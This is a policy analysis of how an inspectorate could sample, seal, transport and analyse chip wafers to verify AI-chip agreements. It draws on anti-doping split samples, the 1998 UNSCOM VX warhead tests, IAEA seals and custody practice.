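Engineers who build blockchain systems face the same difficulty when they depend on processors whose makers they don't trust. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* is a set of workshop notes posted on the forum of Flashbots, a research organisation that works on the Ethereum blockchain. The participants wanted a way to detect hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits that a manufacturer hides in a chip. They assumed that any adequate analysis would destroy the chip, and asked how anyone could then check the analyst's conclusion.

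Buying a few extra chips and testing them privately wouldn't be enough, because the manufacturer could collude with the company that runs the chips, and that company has to convince several customers at once. A chip inspectorate similarly has to convince governments that don't trust each other.

The participants sketched a scheme in which a public ledger lists every chip in a batch, random numbers pick the chips for analysis, and the analysts publish their results. Some of the listed chips could be deliberately spoiled to catch analysts who don't do the work. The participants couldn't say what should happen when an analyst misses a spoiled chip or reports a problem in a chip that nobody spoiled. An inspectorate would face the second case after a true finding, because the analyst's accusation may be the only evidence left. One suggestion was to do the analysis in public, like a recount of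 votes.

For many violations, an analyst could probably stop halfway and use what remains of the chip as proof. Analysts usually remove a chip's layers from the top, imaging each one before they polish or etch it away, so the remains can confirm anything in the layers they haven't reached.

| Analysis stops after | What a second laboratory can still check | What exists only as images |
|---|---|---|
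| Infrared imaging | The whole die | Nothing |
| Removal of the upper wiring | Lower wiring, transistors, size and number of blocks | Long connections between blocks |
| Removal of all the wiring | Transistors, size and number of blocks | All connections |
| A cross-section through one corner | Everything outside the cut | A thin slice |

If an operator built a larger accelerator than it declared, the extra blocks of transistors would survive until the last stage of layer removal, and an analyst who stopped there could hand over the die for anyone to count them. If a change in the upper wiring weakened a control, the evidence would be among the first things removed. In that case the laboratory could remove layers from only part of the die, leaving the rest for a second laboratory. This works well for accelerators, which contain dozens of copies of the same computing block, but a control processor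 may exist only once on each die, so the second laboratory would have to look for the change on another die.

The remains are evidence only if they came from the right chip. The workshop's participants noted that a chip usually proves its identity with secrets it can't use once it has stopped working, and they suggested a watermark as a possible way to link the remains to the chip. The inspectors' records are another possible link. Analysts work from the front, so they could leave much of the back surface intact to compare with earlier images. They could also preserve the corner with the fuses that hold the chip's electronic ID. Nobody seems to have tested how well this works on a die that has lost its wiring.

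In an addition to the notes, the participants mentioned two promising ways to avoid the problem. One is X-ray ptychography, and the other is infrared imaging combined with scan chains, the built-in circuits that engineers use to test a chip. Either would let a second laboratory examine the same die.

### The A and B samples in sport

In sport, a positive test needs confirmation before it proves a violation. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *The 2027 Code Companion for Athletes* (2026), accepts any of three kinds of proof that a banned substance was in an athlete's sample:

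- The A sample is positive, the athlete gives up the right to have the B sample analysed, and nobody analyses it.
- The B sample confirms the A sample.
- The laboratory splits one bottle in two, and the second part confirms the first or the athlete waives the second analysis.

WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2021), the edition that the new one replaces, also has an article on splitting a bottle. A laboratory might do this when only one bottle is usable. Splitting the bottle guards against a mistake in the analysis, but not against earlier tampering with the bottle.

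An anti-doping organisation may have an athlete's B sample analysed even if the athlete waives the second analysis. From the time it tells the athlete that a sample is the basis for a charge until the case ends, it needs the athlete's consent or a hearing body's approval to run additional tests on that sample. A chip agreement could copy both rules to stop the operator from blocking the opening of a reserve sample and the inspectorate from testing repeatedly until it gets the result it wants.

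Under the new Code, organisations must provisionally suspend an athlete after a positive A sample for many substances, without waiting for the B sample. If the B sample then fails to confirm the result, the suspension for having the substance in the sample ends, and the athlete may rejoin an event if that is still possible without otherwise affecting it. The organisation can still try to prove that the athlete used the substance, and WADA allows it to use reliable data from one sample alone if it satisfactorily explains why the other didn't confirm the result.

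This rule protects athletes well against a contaminated instrument or a mislabelled tube, but not against someone replacing the contents of both bottles with the same decoy, as happened at Sochi. Similarly, if someone replaces the whole wafer on its way to the saw, all five portions will give the same wrong result.

### Iraq's warheads, 1998

Iraq declared that it had filled 45 "special" missile warheads before the 1991 Gulf War, 25 with biological agents and 20 with a mixture of alcohols. It had since destroyed them. In 1998 UNSCOM, the UN commission that preceded UNMOVIC, wanted to know whether any of them had held the nerve agent VX. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of its role in the 2003 war, gives the order of the analyses.

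A US laboratory first tested samples from 46 warhead fragments. In June it reported chemicals similar to those at a site where Iraq had dumped VX, including a stabiliser used with VX and substances that VX breaks down into. IPS's *Experts See Evidence of Chemical Weapon* (1998) put the number of positive fragments at 11. The laboratory was at a US military base in Maryland, which the Iraqis saw as a sign of bias. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Iraq And UNSCOM Wait for Final VX Verdict* (1998) reported Iraq's claim that American scientists had fabricated the evidence.

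On 14 July an UNSCOM team that included French and Swiss experts collected new samples, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1998). The samples went to laboratories in France and Switzerland accredited under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the US laboratory tested another set.

| Laboratory | Fragments | Traces of nerve agent | Traces of a decontamination compound |
|---|---|---|---|
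| United States, reported in June | 46, from the 45 warheads | VX-related chemicals in 11 fragments | Not reported |
| United States, second round | Different ones, from the 20 "alcohol" warheads | None | Yes, in 5 samples |
| France | 40 others, from the same 20 warheads | A breakdown product of a nerve agent, in 1 sample | Yes |
| Switzerland | The same 40 as France | None | Yes |

The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Concludes Iraq Lied About Nerve Gas Arsenal* reported that the trace the French laboratory found could have come from VX or sarin. Disarmament Diplomacy wrote that the team took 80 fragments out of Iraq for the French and Swiss laboratories, twice the Inquiry's figure. Half of them may have gone to the US laboratory, but this is a guess.

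In September a reporter asked the US Department of Defense's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, why the French and Swiss laboratories had not confirmed the American result. Bacon replied that the United States stood by its findings, according to the DoD transcript (1998).

Both positions were possible because nobody had repeated the first analysis on the same material. The later rounds used different fragments. If those had carried traces as often as the first 46, the French and Swiss laboratories would each have expected about ten positives among their 40 fragments. The French laboratory found one and the Swiss laboratory found none. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but the June fragments came from all 45 warheads and the later ones from only 20. The warheads may have differed, the US laboratory may have been wrong, or, after the June report, someone may have cleaned the fragments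 that stayed in Iraq. A sealed reserve from the original 46 would have let another laboratory check the US result directly.

The French and Swiss laboratories came closest to testing a split sample because they worked on the same 40 fragments, but their results still differed on one. Neither laboratory necessarily made a mistake, since residue on old metal is patchy and may be present in one laboratory's portion but not the other's. Matched dies should give more consistent results, because a circuit is part of the silicon and the analyst knows where to look for it.

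In the repeat analyses, all three laboratories found breakdown products of a decontamination compound and the same unidentified substances in many samples. This made it hard to argue that the laboratories were incompetent or that one government had invented everything. The breakdown products also weakened Iraq's claim that the warheads had held only alcohol, since there is no obvious reason to decontaminate such a warhead. Experts who met in New York that October advised asking Iraq to explain the nerve-agent products and the stabiliser.

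It remained unclear whether the warheads had held VX, and UNMOVIC still listed VX among the key unresolved issues in March 2003. The United Nations attributed much of the uncertainty to Iraq's destruction of its stocks and records in 1991. It also regretted that inspectors had examined the warhead fragments in 1992 but hadn't sampled them thoroughly until 1998, and it recommended routine sampling from the start of an inspection effort.

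### When the portions disagree

If the first laboratory finds a prohibited design and the second does not, the inspectorate should start with checks that destroy nothing more. It can compare both sets of dies, or their remains, with the fingerprints recorded when the wafer was cut, which would expose a swap at either laboratory. It can then have the laboratories exchange remains and examine each other's dies. If both see the extra blocks in the first laboratory's dies but not in the second's, both reports were right and the wafer carried both designs.

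A mixed wafer is a realistic cause of disagreement between the laboratories. An operator could change masks during the exposure and print the prohibited design on only two of the 40 inner dies. If the two fall in different groups of five, there is a 56% chance that exactly one laboratory receives a prohibited die and an 8% chance that both do. Dismissing every finding the second laboratory couldn't repeat would therefore clear this operator most of the time. The infrared images taken before cutting would help if the two designs differ in their large blocks.

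If exchanging the remains does not explain the conflict, a third laboratory can open the reserve for disputes. WADA's rule suggests that, in the meantime, an unconfirmed result could end any immediate penalty on the operator while leaving the inspectorate free to use other evidence, such as production records or a new inspection.

The other wafers in the lot may be part of that evidence, and they belong to the operator, which could ship or scrap them within days. Inspectors could seal the rest of the carrier when they take their sample, but holding up to 24 finished wafers for months would be expensive for an operator that has done nothing wrong. Sealing one more wafer from the same carrier costs far less, and gives inspectors another wafer to test if the dispute is over how the first was cut.

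## Sealing, transporting and storing samples

Each wafer that inspectors take has to arrive in a condition that still allows analysis and an identity check. The packing methods below are ordinary chip-industry practice, and most of the evidence on seals comes from the IAEA. The rules for hand-overs and failures are based on reasoning.

### Packing

A bare 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 g and is roughly as thick as a credit card. It cracks easily, usually from a nick in the edge. Chip companies send single wafers in flat plastic cases that touch only the rim. The plastic conducts slightly, so static charge drains away instead of jumping into the circuit. The case goes into a moisture-proof bag with a drying agent and a card that changes colour if damp air gets in. Loose dies travel in trays with one pocket per die, or on a tacky gel that stops them moving.

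The inspectorate would put all this and a small device that records shocks, temperature and light into a hard, padded container that it can seal.

Transport damage would rarely stop a laboratory from identifying a design, since even a broken wafer usually contains some complete dies. To prevent that, someone would have to grind off or dissolve the patterned layers, or crush the silicon. Ordinary damage is more likely to interfere with the sample's identity check.

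| Hazard | Protection | Analysis lost | Could the damage hide a swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakage | Case that grips the rim, padding | Dies that the cracks cross | Yes, if the pieces with the engraved number and the imaged patches are missing |
| Static discharge | Conductive plastic, grounded handling | Electrical tests; the layout survives | Yes, for a die that inspectors know only by its memory start-up pattern |
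| Moisture | Sealed bag, drying agent | Some tests that need clean metal contacts | Rarely, though corrosion can obscure surface marks |
| Particles and rubbing | Clean case that touches nothing but the rim | Very little after cleaning | Yes, if scratches cover the recorded texture |

An operator that has put a decoy in the container would want any damage to fall on the features that inspectors recorded. Inspectors can guard against this by recording patches in several parts of the wafer and not telling the people who transport it which patches they chose. If a shock destroys every recorded patch but leaves the rest of the wafer intact, inspectors should suspect a swap.

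Weighing the closed container at each hand-over is an easy extra check. The usual tolerance on the thickness of a new wafer is about 20 micrometres either way, which corresponds to about 3 g of silicon, so a good scale might detect a carelessly chosen decoy. But the operator could weigh its own wafers and choose a decoy that closely matches the original.

### What a seal records

A seal has to show if someone got in, even though it doesn't keep anyone out, and an inspector has to be able to confirm that it is the seal originally fitted. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes both as IAEA requirements. Each seal needs an identity that an inspector can measure but nobody can reproduce, and nobody should be able to remove and replace its wire without leaving a trace.

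| Seal | How it works | What it records | How inspectors verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | A copper and brass cap snaps shut over the ends of a wire loop | Nothing over time; marks inside the cap identify it | They check the wire and the container, cut the wire and take the seal to headquarters |
| Fibre-optic | Closing the seal cuts some strands of a plastic fibre loop at random | The pattern of light that the remaining strands carry | They photograph the pattern on site and compare it with the photograph taken at closing |
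| Electronic | A device sends light through a fibre loop and notices any interruption | The time of each opening and closing | They read the device's log, on site or in some cases remotely |
| Field-verifiable passive seal | An aluminium and polycarbonate body closes over a wire loop, with no tools or battery | Nothing over time; an etched pattern identifies it | They check it on site with a handheld reader |

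The metal cap seal has been in use since the 1960s, according to IAEA's *Small device, big effect*. Each has a number and a unique marking, which IAEA inspectors record before fitting it. The field-verifiable seal is gradually replacing the metal cap. IAEA reports that a new electronic seal, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, has begun to replace the Electronic Optical Sealing System and was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025.

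In 2021 the IAEA verified more than 17,000 passive seals, which have no electronics. In 2023 it verified 26,000 seals but collected only 565 nuclear material samples, or one for every 46 seals. Most of its seals therefore close things other than parcels, such as storage casks, hatches and camera housings, sometimes for years. A chip sample would need a seal for only days or weeks, which is easier in one way because an adversary would have less time to tamper with the seal.

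The main drawback of the metal cap also matters less for a parcel, which is usually going to the inspectorate anyway. But nobody can authenticate a metal cap along the way. A team that discovers a false seal at the departure airport can be back at the fab that afternoon, but if an inspector discovers it in the cutting room a week after the visit, the fab has had a week to ship or scrap the rest of the lot. IAEA staff gave similar reasons for wanting a seal they could check in the field. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* that verification on the spot could make inspectors' work more timely.

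Unlike a passive seal, an electronic seal records when a package was opened, which often identifies who had the package then. A chip container is probably best protected by one electronic seal and one passive seal that can be verified in the field. An intruder would then have to defeat two devices that work on different principles, and the passive seal would still show tampering if the electronic seal's battery died.

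### How far to trust a seal

In the 1990s and 2000s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tested well over a hundred kinds of seals, including some used to guard nuclear material. The team reported that it could open and restore every kind without being detected by an ordinary inspection, and that most took only minutes. Expensive and electronic seals did not perform reliably better than cheap ones.

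Johnston's team also found that many of the weaknesses had inexpensive remedies, often better inspection. People who knew which signs to look for caught attacks that a quick glance missed. The results predate the IAEA's newest seals, and the testers mostly assumed routine checking, which is less thorough than the examination a metal cap gets at IAEA headquarters. Even so, the results are a good reason to treat an intact seal as one piece of evidence and to rely on the wafer's fingerprint as well.

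Before shipping its first samples, a chip inspectorate could have its own staff close, ship and open a few dozen seals of each type to learn what marks normal use leaves on them. The Lausanne examiners had learned the same about the Sochi bottles.

White and colleagues point out that the longer a seal type stays in service, the longer an adversary can exploit any weakness it has found, and that the metal cap seal had been in use for over 45 years. An inspectorate could limit this risk by changing its seal types every few years, but it would have to retrain its staff each time.

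Seals can also raise false alarms. White and colleagues built a prototype called Puck, a small transparent disc full of coloured beads that turn black when air gets in. It survived drops from three metres, but five of 83 prototypes (about 6%) darkened too early, one when its makers took it out of the airless box where they had assembled it and four when they inserted the wire. Staff can replace a seal that fails during fitting, so those cases would do little harm. Slow ageing is a worse problem. Every version that could take a wire darkened noticeably, and after three or four months at room temperature some were dark enough for an inspector to mistake them for opened seals. At 55 °C, a temperature that a closed van in the sun can approach, the prototypes were visibly darker within four days.

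Puck is experimental, and the IAEA does not use it. The agency's own electronic equipment is much more dependable. The IAEA reports that its cameras, measurement systems and electronic seals together were more than 99.9% reliable in the year to June 2025, counting failures per use. If a chip inspectorate matched that figure and used 200 electronic seals a year, it would see a failure not caused by tampering about once in five years.

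### Moving the package

Almost 55% of the thefts of radioactive material that states have reported to an IAEA database happened during transport, and in more than 59% of those cases nobody has recovered the material, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported incidents in 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).

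These figures describe theft, which the owner of a stolen source usually notices. An operator that swaps a wafer wants the parcel to arrive on time so that the swap goes unnoticed. The figures still suggest that goods are less protected in transit than in a building, and a swap needs the same kind of opportunity as a theft.

A case for a single wafer is about 35 cm square and a few centimetres deep, so an inspector could carry it onto an aircraft as hand luggage. Two inspectors of different nationalities could keep it in sight for the whole journey, taking turns to sleep. A commercial courier is cheaper, but the parcel passes through sorting centres where dozens of people can reach it and few sign for it. Two air tickets are a small expense compared with a second visit to the fab, which a failed shipment may require.

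**Customs.** If customs officers insist on opening the box, they will be the first people to handle the wafer since the inspectors packed it. The host state can avoid this by sending a representative to watch the packing and attach its own seal. At the airport, officers would check that seal and X-ray the box to confirm that it holds a single disc. If they still want to open it, the agreement should require them to do so in a clean area in front of an inspector, who then reseals the box and records the new seal numbers.

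Duty paperwork is a smaller problem. A carnet is a document that lets companies take samples across borders without paying duty, but it requires the holder to take the goods back out of the country, which is a problem if a laboratory has dissolved some of them for analysis.

**Diplomatic protection.** The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations forbids states to open or detain a diplomatic bag, which may contain only diplomatic documents and articles for official use. United Nations bags have the same protection. A new inspectorate would have no such protection until its members granted it, so the agreement would have to declare samples official articles. The host state may fear that inspectors will use a protected bag to carry off other wafers or stolen design files. The host's seal, added after its representative has watched the packing, also addresses this concern.

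**Export licences.** Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to send advanced AI chips to China, and its rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Taiwan also licenses exports of strategic technology. A sample from a Taiwanese fab could therefore need permission from two governments before it reached a laboratory in a third country, and either government could delay the result by processing the application slowly.

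The parties could settle licensing beforehand with a standing licence. It would cover a fixed number of wafers a year, shipped in the inspectorate's containers to destinations named in the agreement. The inspectorate would have to account for every die, including what is left after analysis. Without it, licensing would probably cause longer delays than any other step.

A satellite tracker shows only its own location, so it can't detect that someone has taken the wafer out and left the tracker in the box. This makes it useful mainly for finding unplanned stops. A light sensor inside the container partly makes up for this weakness, because it registers an opening even if the intruder restores the seals.

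Insurance can cover the value of a lost sample but cannot replace it as evidence. The operator and the inspectorate could also disagree about that value, since a leading-edge wafer costs a chip designer something like $20,000, while the working accelerators from it might sell for several hundred thousand. An insurer would want a declared value, and everyone who handled the parcel would then know what it was worth. It is simpler for the inspectorate to buy the wafer at an agreed price when collecting it and bear any loss itself. Operators may care more about the escort than the payout, because no policy will compensate them if their design ends up with a competitor.

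### Storing samples near the fab

Samples could also stay in the host state, in a locked room where the inspectorate and the host state have each fitted a seal to every container. Either side can then tell whether the other has opened a container. The samples need no export licence or customs check, and the operator's design doesn't leave the country. The IAEA does much of its sealing this way, leaving nuclear material in the plant under seals and cameras. In 2023 the agency maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and monitored 165 facilities by remote data transmission.

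Newer tools reduce the labour of sealing containers and reviewing camera footage. Laser curtains, which detect anyone entering a defined space, were in place at five facilities in four states by the end of 2024, and the IAEA offers them as an alternative to sealing each spent-fuel cask. The IAEA has also authorised software that reviews camera footage with machine learning for use at seven facilities in Canada. A cupboard with a few dozen wafer cases would be much easier to watch than a hall of casks.

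The host state's security service would have months to study the room, however, and it controls the building's power, locks and guards. The state can also refuse entry to any sample store on its territory. In Iran, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited nearly all the nuclear facilities that the attacks of June 2025 had left unaffected, but the agency lost track of material at the others. The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* quotes an IAEA report from February 2026 that called for urgent action on this "loss of continuity of knowledge".

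On-site storage suits material that is unlikely to be needed, or that will be needed only if something else goes wrong. The portions for analysis should leave the site at once. The reserve for disputes should be kept abroad, because a dispute gives the host state a reason to block access. The long-term reserve could stay on site under joint seals until the design is old enough that the operator no longer minds exporting it. A leading accelerator is commercially out of date within a few years.

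Choosing where to keep a second wafer from the same carrier is harder. A single intrusion or lost flight can mean the loss of both wafers if they travel together, and the operator has control of the second if it stays at the fab. The inspectorate's own office in the host state would be suitable, provided that the agreement protects those premises from search.

### One package, entry by entry

The log below continues the hypothetical visit in which inspectors drew the wafer in slot 17 of carrier 34. All times are on the fab's clock, because mixing time zones creates false gaps in a log. The weight is for the closed container.

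| Entry | Time | Released by | Received by | Seals | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 10:30 | Packed at the delivery port | Inspectors A and B | Both closed | 2,314.2 g |
| 2 | Mon 15:00 | Inspectors A and B | Storekeeper at the inspectorate's local office | Intact | 2,314.2 g |
| 3 | Wed 08:00 | Storekeeper | Courier | Intact | 2,314.2 g |
| 4 | Wed 09:20 | Courier | Customs officer | Intact | Not taken |
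| 5 | Wed 10:05 | Customs officer | No signature | Intact | Not taken |
| 6 | Wed 11:35 | No signature | Airline cargo agent | Intact | Not taken |
| 7 | Thu 07:30 | Airline cargo agent | Inspector C, at the arrival airport | Intact | Not taken |
| 8 | Thu 09:00 | Inspector C | Technician in the cutting room | Both verified with a reader | 2,314.2 g |

In a complete hand-over, both people sign at the same time. The customs officer signed the package out at 10:05 on Wednesday and the cargo agent signed it in at 11:35, so nobody was responsible for it for 90 minutes. The cause may be ordinary, such as a trolley waiting outside a cargo shed. The gap is visible only because the form has separate columns for the two people. A single entry such as "Wednesday: cleared customs, loaded" would have hidden it.

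To narrow down what happened, the inspectorate can check whether the electronic seal logged an opening, whether the light sensor detected light and whether the tracker left the cargo building. These checks cover only the container. To check the wafer itself, the technician compares it with the images from the fab before anyone cuts it.

The longest exposure in this log, longer than the gap, was the 41 hours the package spent in the local office, from Monday afternoon to Wednesday morning. The log names only one storekeeper for that time, so a bribed storekeeper could have had nearly two days alone with the sample even though every signature is in place. The log should record who opened the storeroom as well as who signed for the package, and the room should need two people to open it.

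People also tidy up records afterwards. The cargo agent could learn of the problem on Thursday and change 11:35 to 10:05. To prevent this, each entry can include a digest of the previous one, and both the inspectorate and the host state can receive a copy within minutes. Anyone who changed an old entry would then have to change every later one, in copies that the other side already holds.

### When custody fails

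A failure in custody doesn't automatically make a result worthless. What survives depends mostly on whether the wafer still matches its fingerprint.

| Failure | Identity check | Results that still count | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing entry, seals intact | Passes | All, with the gap on record | Find out who had the package |
| Broken seal | Passes | Findings about the layout, but not about performance settings | Test the second wafer from the carrier for those settings |
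| Missing entry or broken seal | Impossible, because the recorded features are damaged | Depends on who had access | Open the second wafer and take a new sample |
| Any, or none | Fails twice, on different equipment | None about the fab's production | Keep the item as evidence of a swap and take a new sample at once |

The second row covers the case where someone opens the container and alters the genuine wafer. After the inspectors had left, a person with a test machine could, on many designs, blow more of a die's fuses to make a fast chip look like a slower, permitted one. The layout would be unchanged and the fingerprint would still match, so only the fuse settings would be in doubt.

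Where the identity check is impossible, the inspectorate has to consider who could have reached the wafer and which result they would have wanted. If the gap in custody occurred while the host state's customs service had the package, a finding that the chip is compliant is void, because a decoy would give the same result. A finding that the chip is prohibited deserves some weight, since the host state had no reason to plant one. If the gap occurred in a rival state's airport, a prohibited chip proves little until an analysis of the second wafer or a new sample confirms it.

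The inspectorate should not let a failure simply cancel a sample. If it did, an operator that knew a prohibited wafer was on its way would have an incentive to arrange a broken seal, just as it would to claim that a carrier was stuck. The second wafer from the same carrier removes most of that incentive, because the operator would have to spoil two packages in two places. After a failure, inspectors should take a new sample from the same product line within days.

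A chip inspectorate needs a finding of "no conclusion" for samples with a break in the chain of custody, so that it neither clears nor accuses the operator because of a torn bag. The IAEA's dealings with Iran suggest how to word this finding. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that, without declarations, reports and access to check them, it would not be able to conclude that nobody had diverted nuclear material (IAEA, 2026). This was weaker than an accusation of diversion, which the evidence did not support.

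A single unexplained failure should lead to that finding and a new sample. But if innocent causes spoil 2% of packages, the chance that they would spoil three or more out of ten from the same fab is less than one in a thousand. If that many failed, the inspectorate would be justified in reporting the pattern even though it couldn't explain any one case.

Some failures are violations whatever the wafer turns out to be. The operator or the host state breaks the agreement if it opens a joint seal without an inspector present, except in a fire or similar emergency, or if the evidence shows that a proven swap happened while it held the package. Refusing a replacement sample is also a violation, and there should be a deadline for allowing one, perhaps 14 days. Without a deadline, an operator making prohibited chips could avoid a laboratory result indefinitely by delaying.

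## Deciding where samples are analysed and who sees the results

A laboratory can't check whether a chip is permitted without also learning a good deal about how the chip works and how the fab made it. An honest operator will therefore care as much as a guilty one about where the analysis happens and who is present. The comparison of sites below is based on reasoning, and the methods for protecting secrets come mostly from published proposals and computer-science research.

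### What a die gives away

Designers describe a circuit in code, which software turns into a layout file containing a drawing of each layer the fab will print. The software needs the fab's process design kit, which holds the building blocks and rules of one manufacturing process. According to Flashbots' *ZTEE*, a post on making chip supply chains checkable, fabs keep these kits closed because they reveal how the process works. The fabs' confidentiality agreements also stop designers from publishing layout files. The most advanced open kit that Flashbots mentions is for a 130-nanometre process, about two decades behind the leading edge.

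A laboratory that strips a die and photographs each layer can recover most of the layout without the design files. The shapes and materials of the transistors are the fab's secrets, while the number of computing blocks and the wiring between them are the designer's. Outside firms often own the designs of the memory controllers and clock circuits, and a chip designer who licenses them can't legally publish them.

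A whole wafer also reveals the fab's defect rate. Suppose a laboratory powers up all 64 accelerator dies on a wafer and 29 work. If defects fall at random, the defect density is about 0.1 per square centimetre, give or take 20%, and a competitor could use that figure to estimate the fab's costs. A whole wafer also has intact test structures in the strips between the dies. Engineers use these structures to tune the process, and sawing normally destroys them before any customer sees the chip.

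Operators will probably overstate the damage from disclosure for products already on sale, since anyone can buy one and take it apart, and some firms do this commercially. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs, which may limit the harm from deliberate disclosure. Fabs would still have reason to worry, because an inspectorate would receive fresh wafers every few months, some of them from unreleased products with designs newer than the stolen ones.

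Disclosure could also weaken the agreement, because detailed images of a governance mechanism would help anyone looking for a way around it. Flashbots, which favours open designs, concedes that secrecy slows attackers down.

The party that negotiates with the inspectorate may not own the secrets a sample could reveal. Most chip designers have no factory and depend on foreign ones, especially for the most advanced processes, according to *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST. An analyst from China could end up examining an American company's accelerator that was made in Taiwan. The company and the American and Taiwanese governments would all want a say in the arrangements. In 2022 Taiwan made it a crime to leak "national core key technologies" to foreign powers, and its list of these technologies includes chipmaking at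 14 nanometres and below.

### How much the laboratory needs to see

The exposure depends on which rule the laboratory is checking.

| Question | Least intrusive analysis | What else the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|
| Is the die larger or more powerful than declared? | Infrared image through the back, count of computing blocks | The chip's floor plan |
| Which blocks has the operator switched off? | Electrical test, reading the fuses | Performance, and which blocks failed |
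| Is the required control present and built as agreed? | Layer removal over that block and its surroundings | The control's layout and a small patch of the fab's building blocks |
| Has anyone added or removed a circuit anywhere? | Removal and imaging of every layer | Nearly the whole layout |
| Which manufacturing process did the fab use? | Cross-section under an electron microscope | Transistor dimensions and materials |

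The negotiators can therefore protect secrets by how they write the rules. A limit on the number of computing blocks requires only the first two analyses, whereas a limit tied to the manufacturing process would require examining every sample under the microscope that fab operators fear most.

To check for a required control, Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only certain components, such as a known security module. If the control follows a public design, its logic is not secret. Aarne and Petrie name open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra as possible starting points. But Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier would have to confirm that the module is connected to the rest of the chip, since it could be a decoy. The laboratory would have to trace the module's connections into the designer's circuits, and how far it may trace them would be hard to negotiate.

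### Four places for the laboratory

| Site | Protection of secrets | Risk of substitution | Cost | Whose trust it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the factory | Strongest: nothing leaves the site | High: the operator controls the building between visits | High: one laboratory per factory, mostly idle | The operator's and host state's; rival states would doubt it |
| Jointly run, in the host state | Good: no export, and host-state law applies | Moderate: the host state's security service can reach it | Moderate: one laboratory serves several factories | Both sides', while relations are good |
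| In a third state | Depends on that state's industry and allies | Low at the site, higher on the journey | Low if a suitable laboratory already exists | Partly both sides' |
| The inspectorate's own | Depends on its staff, who come from many states | Lowest at the site, though the sample still has to travel | High to build, then shared by all members | As much as the inspectorate itself has |

A laboratory inside the factory would suit quick checks, such as infrared imaging and reading fuses, which take hours and leave the chip intact. It would suit layer removal poorly, because that work can take weeks and inspectors would have to stay at the fab while the operator's staff controlled the power, the doors and the maintenance of the microscopes. The IAEA's on-site laboratory at Rokkasho makes sense because the samples there are too radioactive and too numerous to ship. Wafers are not radioactive,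 and a fab that gives up ten a year could ship them.

Few third states are suitable hosts for the analysis. Most countries that are good at analysing advanced chips have their own chip companies, which would want to see a competitor's wafer. Countries without a chip industry have less reason to steal the design, but they are also less able to analyse it. UN inspectors did not face this problem when they sent Iraqi warhead fragments to French and Swiss laboratories, because no one there wanted to copy the warheads.

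Using the inspectorate's own laboratory gives the shortest custody record, because the same organisation chooses, carries and analyses the sample. But a biased or infiltrated inspectorate could make the result wrong at any stage, and operators would have no outsider to appeal to. The laboratory's staff are also a concern, because code numbers won't hide a chip's origin from them. States may refuse particular IAEA inspectors, and a chip agreement could similarly let an operator's government refuse particular analysts, up to some limit.

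Using two sites would probably work better than using any single one. A jointly run laboratory in the host state could do the ordinary analysis, so that images of most designs never leave the country. A matched portion of every sample would go abroad, sealed, to the inspectorate's own laboratory. After the host-state laboratory reported its results, a random draw would decide whether the inspectorate opened and analysed its portion.

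Suppose the inspectorate draws one portion in five to open abroad, and the host-state laboratory is corrupt and clears everything. If the inspectorate takes ten samples in a year and all ten are prohibited chips, it has an 89% chance of opening at least one of them. If only one is prohibited, the chance of opening it is 20%, so the inspectorate should open more portions where it has other grounds for suspicion. Four-fifths of an honest operator's portions would stay sealed.

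### Limiting what leaves the room

The parties can agree in advance on a list of yes-or-no questions, and the laboratory reports only the answers. The analysts see the images, the inspectorate's evaluators see the answers, and member governments see a conclusion. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar limit for confidential checks on AI workloads, where the result could be a few bits long.

The list of yes-or-no questions has to be fixed before the analysis. If the inspectorate could add questions as it went along, it could ask whether a layer is thicker than 5 nanometres, then 5.5, and ten such answers would narrow the measurement to about a thousandth of its possible range. But a fixed list lets the operator hide anything it doesn't mention. For example, the operator could redesign its computing blocks to fall just outside the agreed definition, and an analyst who noticed would have no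 way to report it. One remedy is to add the question "Did you see anything that the definitions fail to cover?", with a yes leading to talks between the parties. This reveals one more bit of information and closes much of the gap left by the fixed list.

A bare "no" is also poor evidence in a dispute, so someone has to keep the images behind it.

A laboratory can keep images from leaving by running its microscopes and computers without a network connection, having guards search people on the way out, and storing the drives in a safe with two locks. These measures protect a whole layout quite well because the files are so large. At 5 nanometres per pixel and one byte per pixel, a single layer of an 800 square millimetre die takes up 32 terabytes, and a chip has well over a dozen layers.

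It protects the fab's process much less. An image of a patch 10 micrometres square takes up 4 megabytes and fits on any memory card. Since a chip repeats the same few hundred or few thousand building blocks billions of times, a handful of these images would show a competitor many of them. An experienced engineer could also memorise the important dimensions. Operators can reduce this risk by requiring analysts not to work for a chip company for some years afterwards, but they can't prevent a government from debriefing its own citizens.

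Images can also leak through software trained on them. Analysts use machine learning to trace circuits in microscope images, and laboratories would like to pool their images to train better programs. In federated learning, each laboratory trains on its own images and shares only the resulting changes to the program. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) reports that this improved performance, but it also demonstrates an attack that reconstructed sensitive data from what the participants shared. It concludes that federated learning alone doesn't guarantee privacy.

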